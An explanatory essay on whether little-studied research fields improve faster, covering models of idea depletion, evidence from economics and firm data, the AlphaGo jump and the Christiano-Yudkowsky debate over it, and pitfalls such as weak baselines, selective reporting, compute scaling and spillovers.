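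Crossword-setting, a third invented field, has had two researchers a year for forty years. Its past effort is only 80 researcher-years, less than half of paper-folding's 175, and few people would call it well studied. Yet it is growing by just 5% a year, the same rate as timetabling. It has more easy improvements left but only two people looking for them, and these two effects cancel out, as they do in Kortum's model.

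If both fields expand to 200 researchers, the growth rate in crossword-setting rises to 32%, compared with 9% in timetabling. Crossword-setting had its advantage before the expansion, but two researchers were too few to use it. With 200 researchers, its growth rate will halve in a little over six years.

So someone looking for fields about to improve quickly should look for little past effort and a recent rise in present effort, since neglect alone does not predict fast gains. This adds to the selection bias that Grace noted, because people tend to notice a neglected field once others have started working on it, which is when the law predicts its fastest gains.

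When λ is below 1, the timing of past effort matters as well as the total. Eighty people working on crosswords for one year would also have spent 80 researcher-years, but because of crowding they would have raised A^β by only about a ninth as much as two people working for forty years. A short burst of crowded work can therefore leave many more easy improvements behind than the same number of researcher-years spread over decades, so the total is only a rough guide to depletion.

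### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

All of this assumes that β is greater than zero. The best-known evidence is in Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are ideas getting harder to find?* defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If λ is 1, this equals θA^(−β), so comparing the fall in research productivity with the rise in A gives an estimate of β. Across a range of industries, products and firms, the paper found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply.

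Their leading example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Sustaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If density doubled every two years for about forty years, each doubling needed roughly 15% more researchers than the one before, so mild depletion per doubling can add up to an enormous increase in staff. With λ at 1, a 15% increase per doubling implies a β of about 0.2 and an r of nearly 5.

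For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. With λ again at 1, they estimated β at about 3.1, so r was about 0.32. With that β, doubling productivity divides the output of each researcher by almost nine.

β depends on the scale that researchers use for A, so these estimates don't show that the economy is fifteen times as depleted as chip design. Squaring the measure of efficiency would double its growth rate, halve β and double r without changing anything in the world. Total factor productivity and chip density are very different scales, so the sign of β is easier to compare between them than its size.

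### What the data can separate

Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate β and λ from the same data on the US economy. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%. Both series rise fairly steadily, and their correlation is about 0.974, so it is very hard to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of fewer easy ideas.

If both growth rates were perfectly constant, a β of 3.65 with a λ of 1 would fit them exactly. So would a β of 1.83 with a λ of 0.5, or a β of 0.37 with a λ of 0.1. The ratio of λ to β is about 0.27 in all three pairs, and the data would give no reason to prefer any of them. A model with both parameters set to zero, in which productivity growth doesn't depend on the number of researchers, would fit equally well. That model involves no depletion, because it gives no reason to expect extra researchers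 to speed up growth.

A correlation of ρ multiplies the sample size useful for separating the two parameters by 1 − ρ², so the 67 annual figures carry only as much information for this purpose as about three uncorrelated ones. Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of the law that allows for random variation and estimated β at 5.42 and λ at 1.33, with standard errors of about 2.5 and 0.8. A standard test could not rule out a λ of zero (p = 0.13), and λ was negative in 6 of 100 refits to resampled data. The data are therefore only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity.

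The measure has weaknesses. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, but graduates in 1949 and 2015 were different kinds of workers. They also acknowledged dropping many possible case studies because they lacked a suitable measure of research input. For example, they could not use the falling price of light because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they did not know whose research to count.

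This critique weakens the estimate of the ratio r less than the estimate of either parameter. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* compares the original r of 0.32 with a median of 0.25 (standard error 0.056) among the refits in which λ was positive. Erdil and colleagues accept that if λ is 1, or at least well above zero, both the low r and the finding that ideas get harder to find should be reliable. But support for that condition has to come from outside the data. Since somebody has to write and test each improvement, the condition is a fairly safe assumption for an algorithm field unless most of the improvements come from people who aren't counted.

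### Replies from firm-level data

Two later studies of individual firms, based on confidential US census records, dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort and colleagues ask separately how much research spending it takes to produce a patent and how much growth follows from patents. They object that Bloom and colleagues infer β from slow growth instead of testing it, and can always match the data by choosing a different β for each period or industry. The inference also assumes that growth in ideas translates one for one into growth in output.

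Across all US firms, patents per dollar of research spending rose from 1977 to 2017. Doubling a firm's research budget was associated with about 20% more patents at the start of the period and about 39% more at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken. But the growth that patents did not explain fell, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas.

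Whether this contradicts depletion depends on what a patent represents. If each patent raises efficiency by a fixed percentage, then more patents per dollar means that research is becoming more productive in the sense of the Jones law. If each adds a fixed amount to efficiency, patents per dollar can rise while the growth rate per researcher falls. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, doubling efficiency would raise the number of patents per researcher by 41% and cut growth per researcher by 29%. In that case, the patent record could fit a β of 0.5 but is hard to reconcile with one of 3.1, though patents cover only some ideas.

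The other study, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025), covers manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. It argues that if research productivity in firms were falling by 8 to 10% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, managers would notice and spend less on research. Instead, spending grew, and the marginal return on it has doubled since the 1970s. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research fell over the period, which should have lowered the return firms need, so Ando and colleagues conclude that firms need higher returns because their innovations become obsolete sooner. For example, VisiCalc, the personal-computer spreadsheet introduced in 1979, faced more than 18 rivals and lost its lead soon after Lotus released a better product in 1983.

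Obsolescence of this kind could explain why busy firms add little to national productivity, but it is less directly relevant to an algorithm field. There, A measures the best method available, so it does not fall when a program becomes obsolete. Work on the obsolete program is closer to duplication, so it would tend to reduce λ and leave β unchanged. A firm's return also includes sales taken from competitors, so it can rise while the field as a whole slows down.

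Research productivity may also fall because new researchers are, on average, less suited to the work. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu, who find that average productivity falls as research draws in people who would previously have worked in production, and that the decline is temporary. Similarly, if a small field suddenly became popular, its progress per researcher could fall as less suitable people joined, even with plenty of easy improvements left.

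None of these replies tests depletion within a single field. The patent data show a large shift from older areas to newer ones, as Crawford described. Fort and colleagues found that manufacturing firms' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% by the 2010s, while the share from firms in information, management and professional services reached 66%. Evidence from within fields points towards depletion. In a 2009 study, Benjamin Jones found that as knowledge in a field accumulates, inventors are older when they make their first invention and work in larger teams. This fits the analogy of foragers having to walk farther, and gives some reason to expect a positive β within fields even if β is not positive for the economy as a whole.

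Measuring β within a field requires effort and efficiency to vary separately. If their correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.974, 67 observations would count as about 50 for this purpose instead of three. The most informative histories are those in which staffing jumped, stalled or collapsed while somebody kept measuring the results. Even these can mislead if researchers joined because they could see that progress was about to speed up, since gains that were coming anyway would be attributed to their arrival.

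## What counts as a field: the case of computer Go

The history of computer Go could help separate past effort from present effort. A few developers worked on it for decades, a large team then joined them, and people measured the programs' strength throughout. The programs improved enormously after the large team arrived, which seems to fit the low-hanging-fruit argument if Go was a little-studied field, but that depends on which researchers count as part of the field.

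### Three decades of steady gains

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so players often measure differences in strength in stones. Grace found that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, and that perhaps half of that gain came from faster hardware. Progress was less regular over shorter periods. In the Ing Challenge, where the best programs played strong teenagers, the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not change during a separate three-year period.

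Few people worked on computer Go. Of the 14 programs that Grace lists, individuals or pairs developed nine and university groups five. Even so, the best programs were approaching professional strength. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, the program Zen beat a top professional with a four-stone handicap in March 2012, and another with a three-stone handicap in June 2013. At one stone a year, programs would have matched top professionals in about 2016, although it is unclear how seriously the professionals took these exhibition games.

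### DeepMind's arrival

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, then built AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the program combined a neural network that suggests moves with another that judges positions to guide a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that a single-machine version won 499 of 500 test games against other leading programs.

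*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) argues that judgments of how surprising AlphaGo's performance was should account for hardware, data and effort. DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 members, far more than any earlier Go project that Brundage knew of. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. A version with 48 CPUs and one GPU would have rated only slightly above the programs Zen and Crazy Stone. Other programs were also improving quickly with neural networks. One from Facebook, with only one or two developers, had gained two or three ranks in a few months.

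Brundage also found that AlphaGo appeared close to when the earlier trend suggested it would. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted that they would overtake people in four years, which was off by one year. Go programs departed further from the trend after the match with Lee Sedol. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead has about a 75% chance of winning.

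| Program | Milestone | Elo rating | Hardware used in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | A leading program before AlphaGo | about 1,900 | not given |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 Google AI chips |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 Google AI chips |
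| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | 5,185 | 4 Google AI chips |

The rating for Crazy Stone comes from Google DeepMind (2017), and the others come from Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself, without human games. It rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth as many chips, so more computation during play can't explain that gain. More computation during training may explain some of it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports that the computation used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used a more general form of the method to learn chess and shogi as well as Go (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

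### How far ahead of the trend?

In September 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argued online about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden leaps. Yudkowsky had taken AlphaGo as evidence for leaps, and in January 2016 had described it as breaking the trend by at least a decade. Christiano thought large gains had been available because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go", and he tried to estimate how large those gains were.

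Christiano first measured progress in stones. The best programs of 2012 played at about the level of a strong amateur. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to extra computation during play. This put it close to the old trend. AlphaGo Zero, which he called AlphaZero, then added about eight more stones. He estimated that it was 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend, with about three of them due to computation, and concluded that it was five or six years ahead of schedule.

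Christiano then repeated the calculation in Elo points and decided that this was too low. AlphaGo Zero rated about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, and he estimated that programs had previously gained about 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress, made in 5 years, so 11 years ahead

He subtracted at least two years for hardware and adjusted for the fact that self-play tends to exaggerate rating differences. This suggested a lead of seven to nine years, but his overall best guess was about ten.

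Small choices can change the answer. DeepMind equated one stone with 230 Elo points, and Christiano used this conversion without fully trusting it. With it, a trend of one stone a year would be 230 points a year instead of 200, and the lead would be about nine years before any subtractions. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also measures jumps in years of past progress, and its definition leaves how to extend the trend to judgement.

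Before Christiano made the revision, Yudkowsky had objected to measuring in stones. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like in pawn handicaps, and worried that somebody had searched for a measure that made the past look predictable. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" for a fixed Elo difference, and that the graph of the earlier trend predated AlphaGo. Both replies are fair, but the change of scale still nearly doubled his estimate. Handicaps are also an uneven measure, because their effect on winning chances depends on the players' skill. As a commenter in the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* explains, a small head start adds a few percentage points to an amateur's chance of winning, more to a top professional's, and would decide a game between perfect players.

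The two also disagreed about what the jump meant. In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, on Issa Rice's wiki, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with very little innovation over existing AI technology, so gradual progress in the underlying methods had not produced gradual progress in the game. Christiano thought a jump in a game that few people were trying to master was weak evidence about technologies with large industries behind them.

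These positions are more compatible than they sound. If researchers in other fields had already developed most of the necessary methods, a team that brought them to Go could make large gains with few new ideas. Silver and colleagues tested two of the changes between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero by training different networks on the same games. Switching to a residual network, a design borrowed from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points, which by itself equals three years of progress on Christiano's trend. Merging two separate networks into one added about another 600.

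### The boundary objection

Christiano's explanation uses a general model in which progress can jump while few people work in a field and becomes smoother once many people have picked the low-hanging fruit. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, objected that the model's predictions depend on where one draws the field's boundary. After any surprise, a defender of the model can draw the boundary narrowly enough that the field counts as uncrowded.

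The Wright brothers were among very few people trying to build powered aeroplanes, so the model allows for a jump in progress. But many more people worked on flight as a whole, including balloons and airships, and the model predicts smoother progress there. The model gives no way to decide whether the Wrights' field was powered aeroplanes or flight as a whole.

Changing a field's boundary also changes what counts as progress. The first Wright Flyer was a breakthrough in the small field of heavier-than-air machines, but only a small advance in the larger field of transport, because it was hardly useful for carrying people. Christiano pointed out that aeroplanes needed much more development before they mattered, and he thought this was closely related to why so few people had worked on them.

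Kosoy's other example was startups that succeed where large companies have failed. Software is a crowded field, but a defender can say that the startup was the only one working on its particular problem. If a small group one day transformed AI with some new "Technology X", a defender could likewise say that few people had been working on Technology X, even though AI was crowded.

She also suggested that cause and effect might be reversed. A field that offers many small, valuable improvements will attract many people, while one that offers only a few large improvements has room for few people. Small fields would then progress in jumps because of the kind of discoveries they contain, even if nobody had neglected them.

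### Replies to the objection

One commenter replied that progress should be jumpier in narrower fields because it is averaged over fewer problems. Suppose a field consists of 100 problems, and each year researchers make one of them, in turn, 16 times as efficient. Efficiency on each problem stays flat for 99 years and then rises 16-fold, while average efficiency across the field (the geometric mean) grows steadily by 2.8% a year. Efficiency on each problem also grows by an average of 2.8% a year over the century, so defining the field more narrowly produces larger jumps but not faster growth.

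The reply therefore explains why a narrow field might have larger jumps, but not why narrow fields would grow faster on average. Kosoy accepted the point about averaging but doubted that it would remove every jump. If a few discoveries matter far more than the rest, a sensible average gives them more weight, and progress in the whole field can still jump.

Another commenter replied that the startup example has to include the failures. If startups as a group earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, something would be wrong with the model. If they earned 10% with failures included, the few successes would look like the ordinary reward for taking risks. Kosoy answered that average returns can be smooth even when actual outcomes jump suddenly.

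Each is right about a different version of the claim. One version is that little-studied fields sometimes make large jumps, which a single example can show. The other is that they grow faster on average, and testing that requires counting the fields that went nowhere. Suppose small teams take on 20 neglected problems, and one team achieves a 100-fold improvement while the other 19 make no progress. The geometric mean improvement is 100^(1/20), or about 1.26-fold, which is less than a crowded field gains by doubling its efficiency once.

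In his own reply, Christiano argued that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. People in a small field may ignore it until it takes the lead, but in a large field they usually notice earlier and invest heavily before it overtakes, so outsiders can see the performance of the two approaches converging. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. This makes the model easier to test, because it predicts that investment will come before the crossover in large fields, wherever their internal boundaries lie.

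Another participant thought a poor start might make the eventual change more abrupt. Few people work on a new approach while it performs worse than the established one, which leaves more room for rapid improvement once researchers switch to it. This applies the low-hanging-fruit argument to an approach instead of a field, and Go gives it some support. Neural-network programs from small teams were already improving before AlphaGo's victory became public, but they would have given observers only months of warning.

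When asked about jumps in algorithms, Christiano said his impression was that people usually find a reasonably good algorithm quickly, even in fairly small communities, and then improve it slowly. He guessed that big jumps account for about 10% of progress (measured on a logarithmic scale) on problems people care about, but he warned that his knowledge of algorithms wasn't deep.

### Counting the effort

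The boundary also determines how much effort a field appears to have received. There are at least three ways to draw it around computer Go.

| Who belongs to the field | Effort before AlphaGo | Effect of DeepMind's arrival | Reading of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| People writing Go programs | A few dozen people | Large increase | New effort reached a neglected problem |
| Researchers on all game-playing programs | More, already including DeepMind's work on Atari games | Small increase | Researchers moved from one game to another |
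| All machine-learning researchers | Thousands of people | Almost none | Methods from a crowded field reached a new use |

Even under the narrowest definition of the field, it isn't clear that DeepMind added enough people to explain the acceleration. By Christiano's figures, ratings rose by about 640 points a year from 2012 to 2017, 3.2 times the earlier rate. If rating points track the logarithm of efficiency, as they roughly do in chess, then under the Jones law, ignoring depletion, the faster rate would take 3.2 times as much effort if λ is 1 and about 18 times as much if λ is 0.4.

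Counting people and counting hours can lead to opposite conclusions about the same project. If the five university groups on Grace's list had about four members each, the list represents 30 to 40 people, and DeepMind's 15 to 20 would have increased that number by only about half. But if the earlier developers spent an average of a fifth of their working time on Go, they amounted to about seven full-time researchers, and a full-time team from DeepMind would have more than tripled the total. That increase is enough if λ is 1 but far too small if λ is 0.4.

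Neither count includes computation or the work of the people who invented residual networks. Christiano's explanation may still be right, but "little investment" has to cover not only the small number of Go programmers but also the small amount of hardware they used and the short time they had spent applying methods from the rest of machine learning.

Where a field's boundary is drawn affects how fast effort appears to grow as well as how large it is, because narrow counts start low, as Erdil and colleagues noted. If four people work on a problem and 20 more join them from neighbouring specialities, the narrow count rises sixfold, while a broad count that already included all 24 doesn't change.

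The faster measured effort grows, the lower the estimated returns to research. For image recognition, Erdil and colleagues measured effort by counting authors of papers that a database had labelled with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of authors gives returns of 1.45. Efficiency doubled every nine months, which implies that the number of authors grew by about 64% a year. A broader group growing by 20% a year would have given returns of 4.6. It would also have had more past effort, so image recognition would have looked like an older field with higher returns.

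### Fixing the boundary first

These choices make it easy to adjust the answer to fit the theory. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the boundary of the field and the measure of effort before they look at the field's rate of progress. They can seldom rely on the data to make the choice. Erdil and colleagues would ideally use whichever measure of effort best explains progress, but they find that often none of the available measures improves the fit significantly.

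A researcher could start with a measure of performance, such as the strength of Go programs at a fixed time per move, and count the hours everyone spent trying to improve it. The researcher would record methods from elsewhere separately, as spillovers. The same rule would apply to every field compared, including those that later stalled.

Someone who had done this for Go in 2012 would have called it a little-studied field and expected faster progress if a large team arrived. There is some evidence that people did expect this. Brundage cites Alex Champandard's account of a gathering about a year before AlphaGo's victory, where specialists in game AI generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress in Go. Brundage published this only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, so it is weaker evidence than a written forecast, but it suggests the narrow boundary was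 not just an excuse made up afterwards.

For many fields, both a narrow and a broad count will be defensible, and a researcher can commit in advance to reporting the results for each. If little-studied fields improve faster only under the narrow count, the result may reflect how the researcher drew the boundaries, and it would be unsafe to use that finding to forecast a field whose boundaries were drawn differently.

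## Other explanations for fast progress in a small field

Even when researchers fix a field's boundary in advance, a small field can seem to progress quickly for reasons other than easy discoveries. People may have noticed only the small fields that progressed quickly, or measured progress against poor starting methods. The gains may be real but come from bigger computers, a conveniently structured problem or research done elsewhere. Large fields may also be slow because so many people work in them.

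### Selective reporting

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Grace examined two kinds of records of progress in SAT solvers, the programs that do this.

The first kind comes from a regular competition, whose organisers choose the problems before anyone knows how the new solvers will do. Between 2007 and 2011, 189 industrial and handcrafted problems appeared in two consecutive competitions and had at least one successful solver. The best solving time fell by an average of 35% over two years, or 19% a year. For randomly generated problems, it fell by 12% or 29% a year, depending on whether Grace looked at the easier or the harder end of each set. In her summary, Grace gives a lower range of 5–15% a year.

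The second kind comes from João Marques-Silva, who picked problems to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. That is a 16,000-fold speed-up in two years, compared with about 1.5-fold for the competition problems. It isn't clear what hardware he used, but no ordinary upgrade would make a solver thousands of times faster.

The two records cover different years, which weakens the contrast between them. Solvers may have improved faster in the 1990s, when the field was younger, as the low-hanging-fruit argument would predict. Marques-Silva's list seems to support this, since its largest speed-ups tend to come early, but that pattern could also come from the way he chose the problems. By 2001, five of his seven problems took 0.02 seconds or less, which left almost nothing to gain. Any list of problems that went from impossible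 to trivial will show a huge drop in solving times and then little change. His list does include one problem, c6288, that no solver finished within the time limit in any of the years he recorded.

The competition data contain a weaker sign of depletion. Performance on problems that had taken more than 100 seconds improved by 24% a year, compared with only 9% for those that had taken less than one second. Grace points out that if performance improves more on hard problems, progress on any one problem should slow as it gets easier. Chance could produce some of this pattern, because a problem that was unusually slow to solve in one competition will probably be quicker in the next. By one of her measures, the easiest types of random problem took 57% longer two years later. Solvers rarely get that much worse, so the measure must be noisy.

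Small fields are also more likely to top a list of the fastest-improving fields because chance affects their rates more. Suppose 50 small fields and 50 large ones all improve by 20% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points among the small fields and 2 among the large ones. The fastest small field would improve by about 38% and the fastest large one by about 24%, so someone who read only about the fastest fields would conclude that small fields improve faster. A complete list would correct this mistake, because the slowest small field would improve by only about 2% and the slowest large one by about 16%. If low-hanging fruit were responsible, the average small field would improve faster too.

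Grace recommends relying on assessments planned before the results were known, and on problems singled out early. If a field looked fast only because someone chose it for its past speed, its progress should return to an ordinary pace after that choice.

### Weak baselines

Researchers can overstate a gain by comparing a new method with an old one that wasn't the best available. Suppose a field doubles its efficiency every two years, but its researchers measure progress against a method ten times slower than the best one at the start. After two years, they report a 20-fold gain instead of a twofold one, which implies a doubling time of less than six months. After ten years, they report a 320-fold gain instead of a 32-fold one, which implies a doubling time of 1.2 years. Progress appears to have slowed sharply, as it would if the easy gains had run out, even though the true rate never changed.

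The best-documented case is the use of machine learning to solve the equations that describe moving fluids. Engineers have spent decades developing standard numerical methods for this, and newer papers claim neural networks are faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that compared the speed of the two approaches. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster, four reported that it was slower, and two reported similar or mixed results.

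McGreivy and Hakim checked the 76 winning articles against two rules. The first is that methods should be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard method can also run much faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. The second is that the standard method should be an efficient one for the problem. Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule.

They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods. In nine cases, the stronger method was at least 100 times faster than the one in the original article, and in seven it beat the neural network. They concentrated on highly cited articles about relatively simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. But the articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. An outsider who believed the published speed-ups would have thought the new field was full of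 enormous, easy improvements.

Crowded fields have the same problem. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training. Papers proposing new ones often claim to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) got up to a twofold speed-up from AdamW itself by tuning one setting in a widely copied training recipe. Once they had tuned every optimiser with equal care, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

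Metric learning trains networks to place similar items close together. According to *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), many papers in this field reported relative improvements of more than 100% over one classic method, but methods from 2006 and 2019 performed about equally well in a fair comparison.

Weak baselines can make progress look faster than it is even when nobody cheats. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) notes that researchers control the baselines for their own inventions, and that the least careful experiments take the least work and tend to give the most impressive results. A public record of the best known scores seems to help. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) looked at how often papers report a rival method's score as lower than its best result elsewhere. On one dataset, 29.6% of individual results were too low in this sense,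 but papers did better on a group of benchmarks that already had a maintained leaderboard. A small field may lack both a leaderboard and people with the time to check, so the problem could well be worse there. However, none of these studies compares small fields with large ones.

Gains over a careless baseline can be hard to tell apart from low-hanging fruit. The first working program for a new problem is often slapdash, and tidying it up is a real and easy improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, guesses that engineering work on a fixed hardware and training set-up might bring a 20-fold gain over an early slapdash version, but only a threefold gain many months later. The 20-fold gain is low-hanging fruit if the slapdash program was the best anyone had, but it is partly measurement error if a better program was already available. Tuning the old method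 as carefully as the new one removes the error and leaves the real improvement.

### Faster computers and larger scale

Small fields can also improve because their researchers get better computers. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, and differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. The programs' computing power grew by 38% a year, which corresponds to 34 of the 38 points they gained each year. In Go, a tenfold increase was associated with 246 more points, but differences in computing power explained only 49% of the variation.

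The 88% figure probably overstates the role of hardware. Computers and chess algorithms improved over the same decades, so comparing ratings with computing power alone counts gains from better algorithms as gains from hardware. Grace's estimate for chess was closer to half. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Running old and new programs on the same machine removes the effect of hardware more directly.

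But even on equal hardware, the measured gain can depend on how much computation researchers use. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They reversed the modern features of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra computation it then needed. Most features reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from an older network design called the LSTM, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for other inventions, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

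In training runs at a range of sizes, the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation. Extrapolating to the computation typical of notable AI models in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data a factor of 3.7, and all other changes a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the gain.

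A simple example shows how one invention can look like years of steady progress. Suppose a model's error falls with computation C as C^(−a) under the old design and as C^(−b) under the new one, where b is larger than a. To match the new design, the old one needs C^(b/a) units of computation. The new design's efficiency advantage is therefore:

advantage = C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 1.5 times a, the advantage is the square root of C, so it is 10-fold at 100 units of computation and 100-fold at 10,000. At that ratio, if a field uses a hundred times more computation every five years, its measured efficiency will rise tenfold in the same period, even if nobody changes the algorithm again.

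The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers with one extra efficiency feature, each trained with more computation than the last. The transformers' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter objects that the experiments used up to about 10^18 operations, and fewer for LSTMs, but the conclusions reach as far as 10^23. It also argues that better training data explains much of the measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues add that they found very little published advice on how to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap with transformers. In that case, part of the transformer's lead would come from a weak baseline. Their main conclusion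 still held when they changed the estimated difference in scaling between the two designs by 25% in either direction.

If they are right, scale favours fields with a lot of computation. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, they estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's Law. A small field with modest computers should then progress more slowly than a rich one, which is the opposite of the low-hanging-fruit pattern, so scale would not explain why a small field kept up.

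Some inventions help less as models grow. Wen and colleagues found that the fastest optimisers they tested, including Muon from the nanoGPT speedrun, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Anyone comparing a small field with a large one therefore has to ask how each gain changes with scale.

### Problem structure

Some designs can be improved one part at a time, while in others every change upsets something else. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects the costs of d components, including itself. At each attempt, an inventor picks a component at random, draws new costs for all d of them, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls. After many attempts,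 t, the cost of the whole technology follows:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

The parameter γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1 and components don't affect one another, so that d is also 1, each doubling of attempts halves the cost. If d is 3 instead, each doubling cuts the cost by only about 20%, because a change has to work for three components at once.

This model turns out to be a version of the Jones law. If efficiency A is the inverse of cost, the equation behind the formula becomes:

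(1/A)(dA/dt) = K A^(−γd)

Here K is a constant, and the depletion parameter β equals γd. If the number of attempts is proportional to research effort, λ is 1. The total number of components affects K, and therefore the length of the slow start, but it does not affect β. So how fast a field's easy improvements run out depends on the structure of its problem.

Two fields with the same history can therefore progress at different rates. With constant effort and γ at 1, the long-run growth rate after t years is 1/(dt). Growth slows to 2.5% a year after forty years in a field whose components are independent (d = 1), but after ten years in a field where each change affects four components (d = 4). Someone comparing the two fields at the same age might attribute the difference in growth to past effort when it came from the design.

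When some components are more closely connected to the others, the components that are slowest to improve dominate the total cost. With a single bottleneck, the model produces long stalls and occasional large jumps, but when several components are equally slow, their jumps average out and progress is steadier. A bottleneck can therefore also explain a sudden leap in a field that nobody had neglected.

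McNerney and colleagues built the model to explain falling costs in technologies such as solar cells and transistors, where each doubling of production typically cuts costs by about 20%. They did not test it on algorithms. Nothing in the model implies that small fields have simpler designs. If anything, people may have avoided a field because its problem was hard to split up. A separable problem could easily explain fast progress in one small field, but separability explains a general pattern only if small fields tend to have more separable problems.

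### Spillovers

McNerney's model leaves out discoveries made elsewhere. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) makes this criticism of several such models and treats the exchange between science and technology as an important influence on how fast performance improves. A small field can steadily receive methods from other fields, and a count of its own researchers leaves out the work that produced them.

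A project's gains can come partly from people outside it. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the language-model project nanochat can train a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. The post's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better training data a factor of 8, better learning algorithms a factor of 5, and engineering for particular machines a factor of 2.5. Many of those gains came from chip makers, dataset builders and researchers at large laboratories. Dividing the whole gain by the number of people who work on nanochat would therefore greatly overstate their productivity.

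Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, shows the accounting problem more clearly. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, and took about 3% as much computation to train. Counting only DistilBERT's own training, the gain is more than 30-fold. But DistilBERT could not have been trained this way without BERT, and including BERT's training brings the total to about 103% of the computation used for BERT alone.

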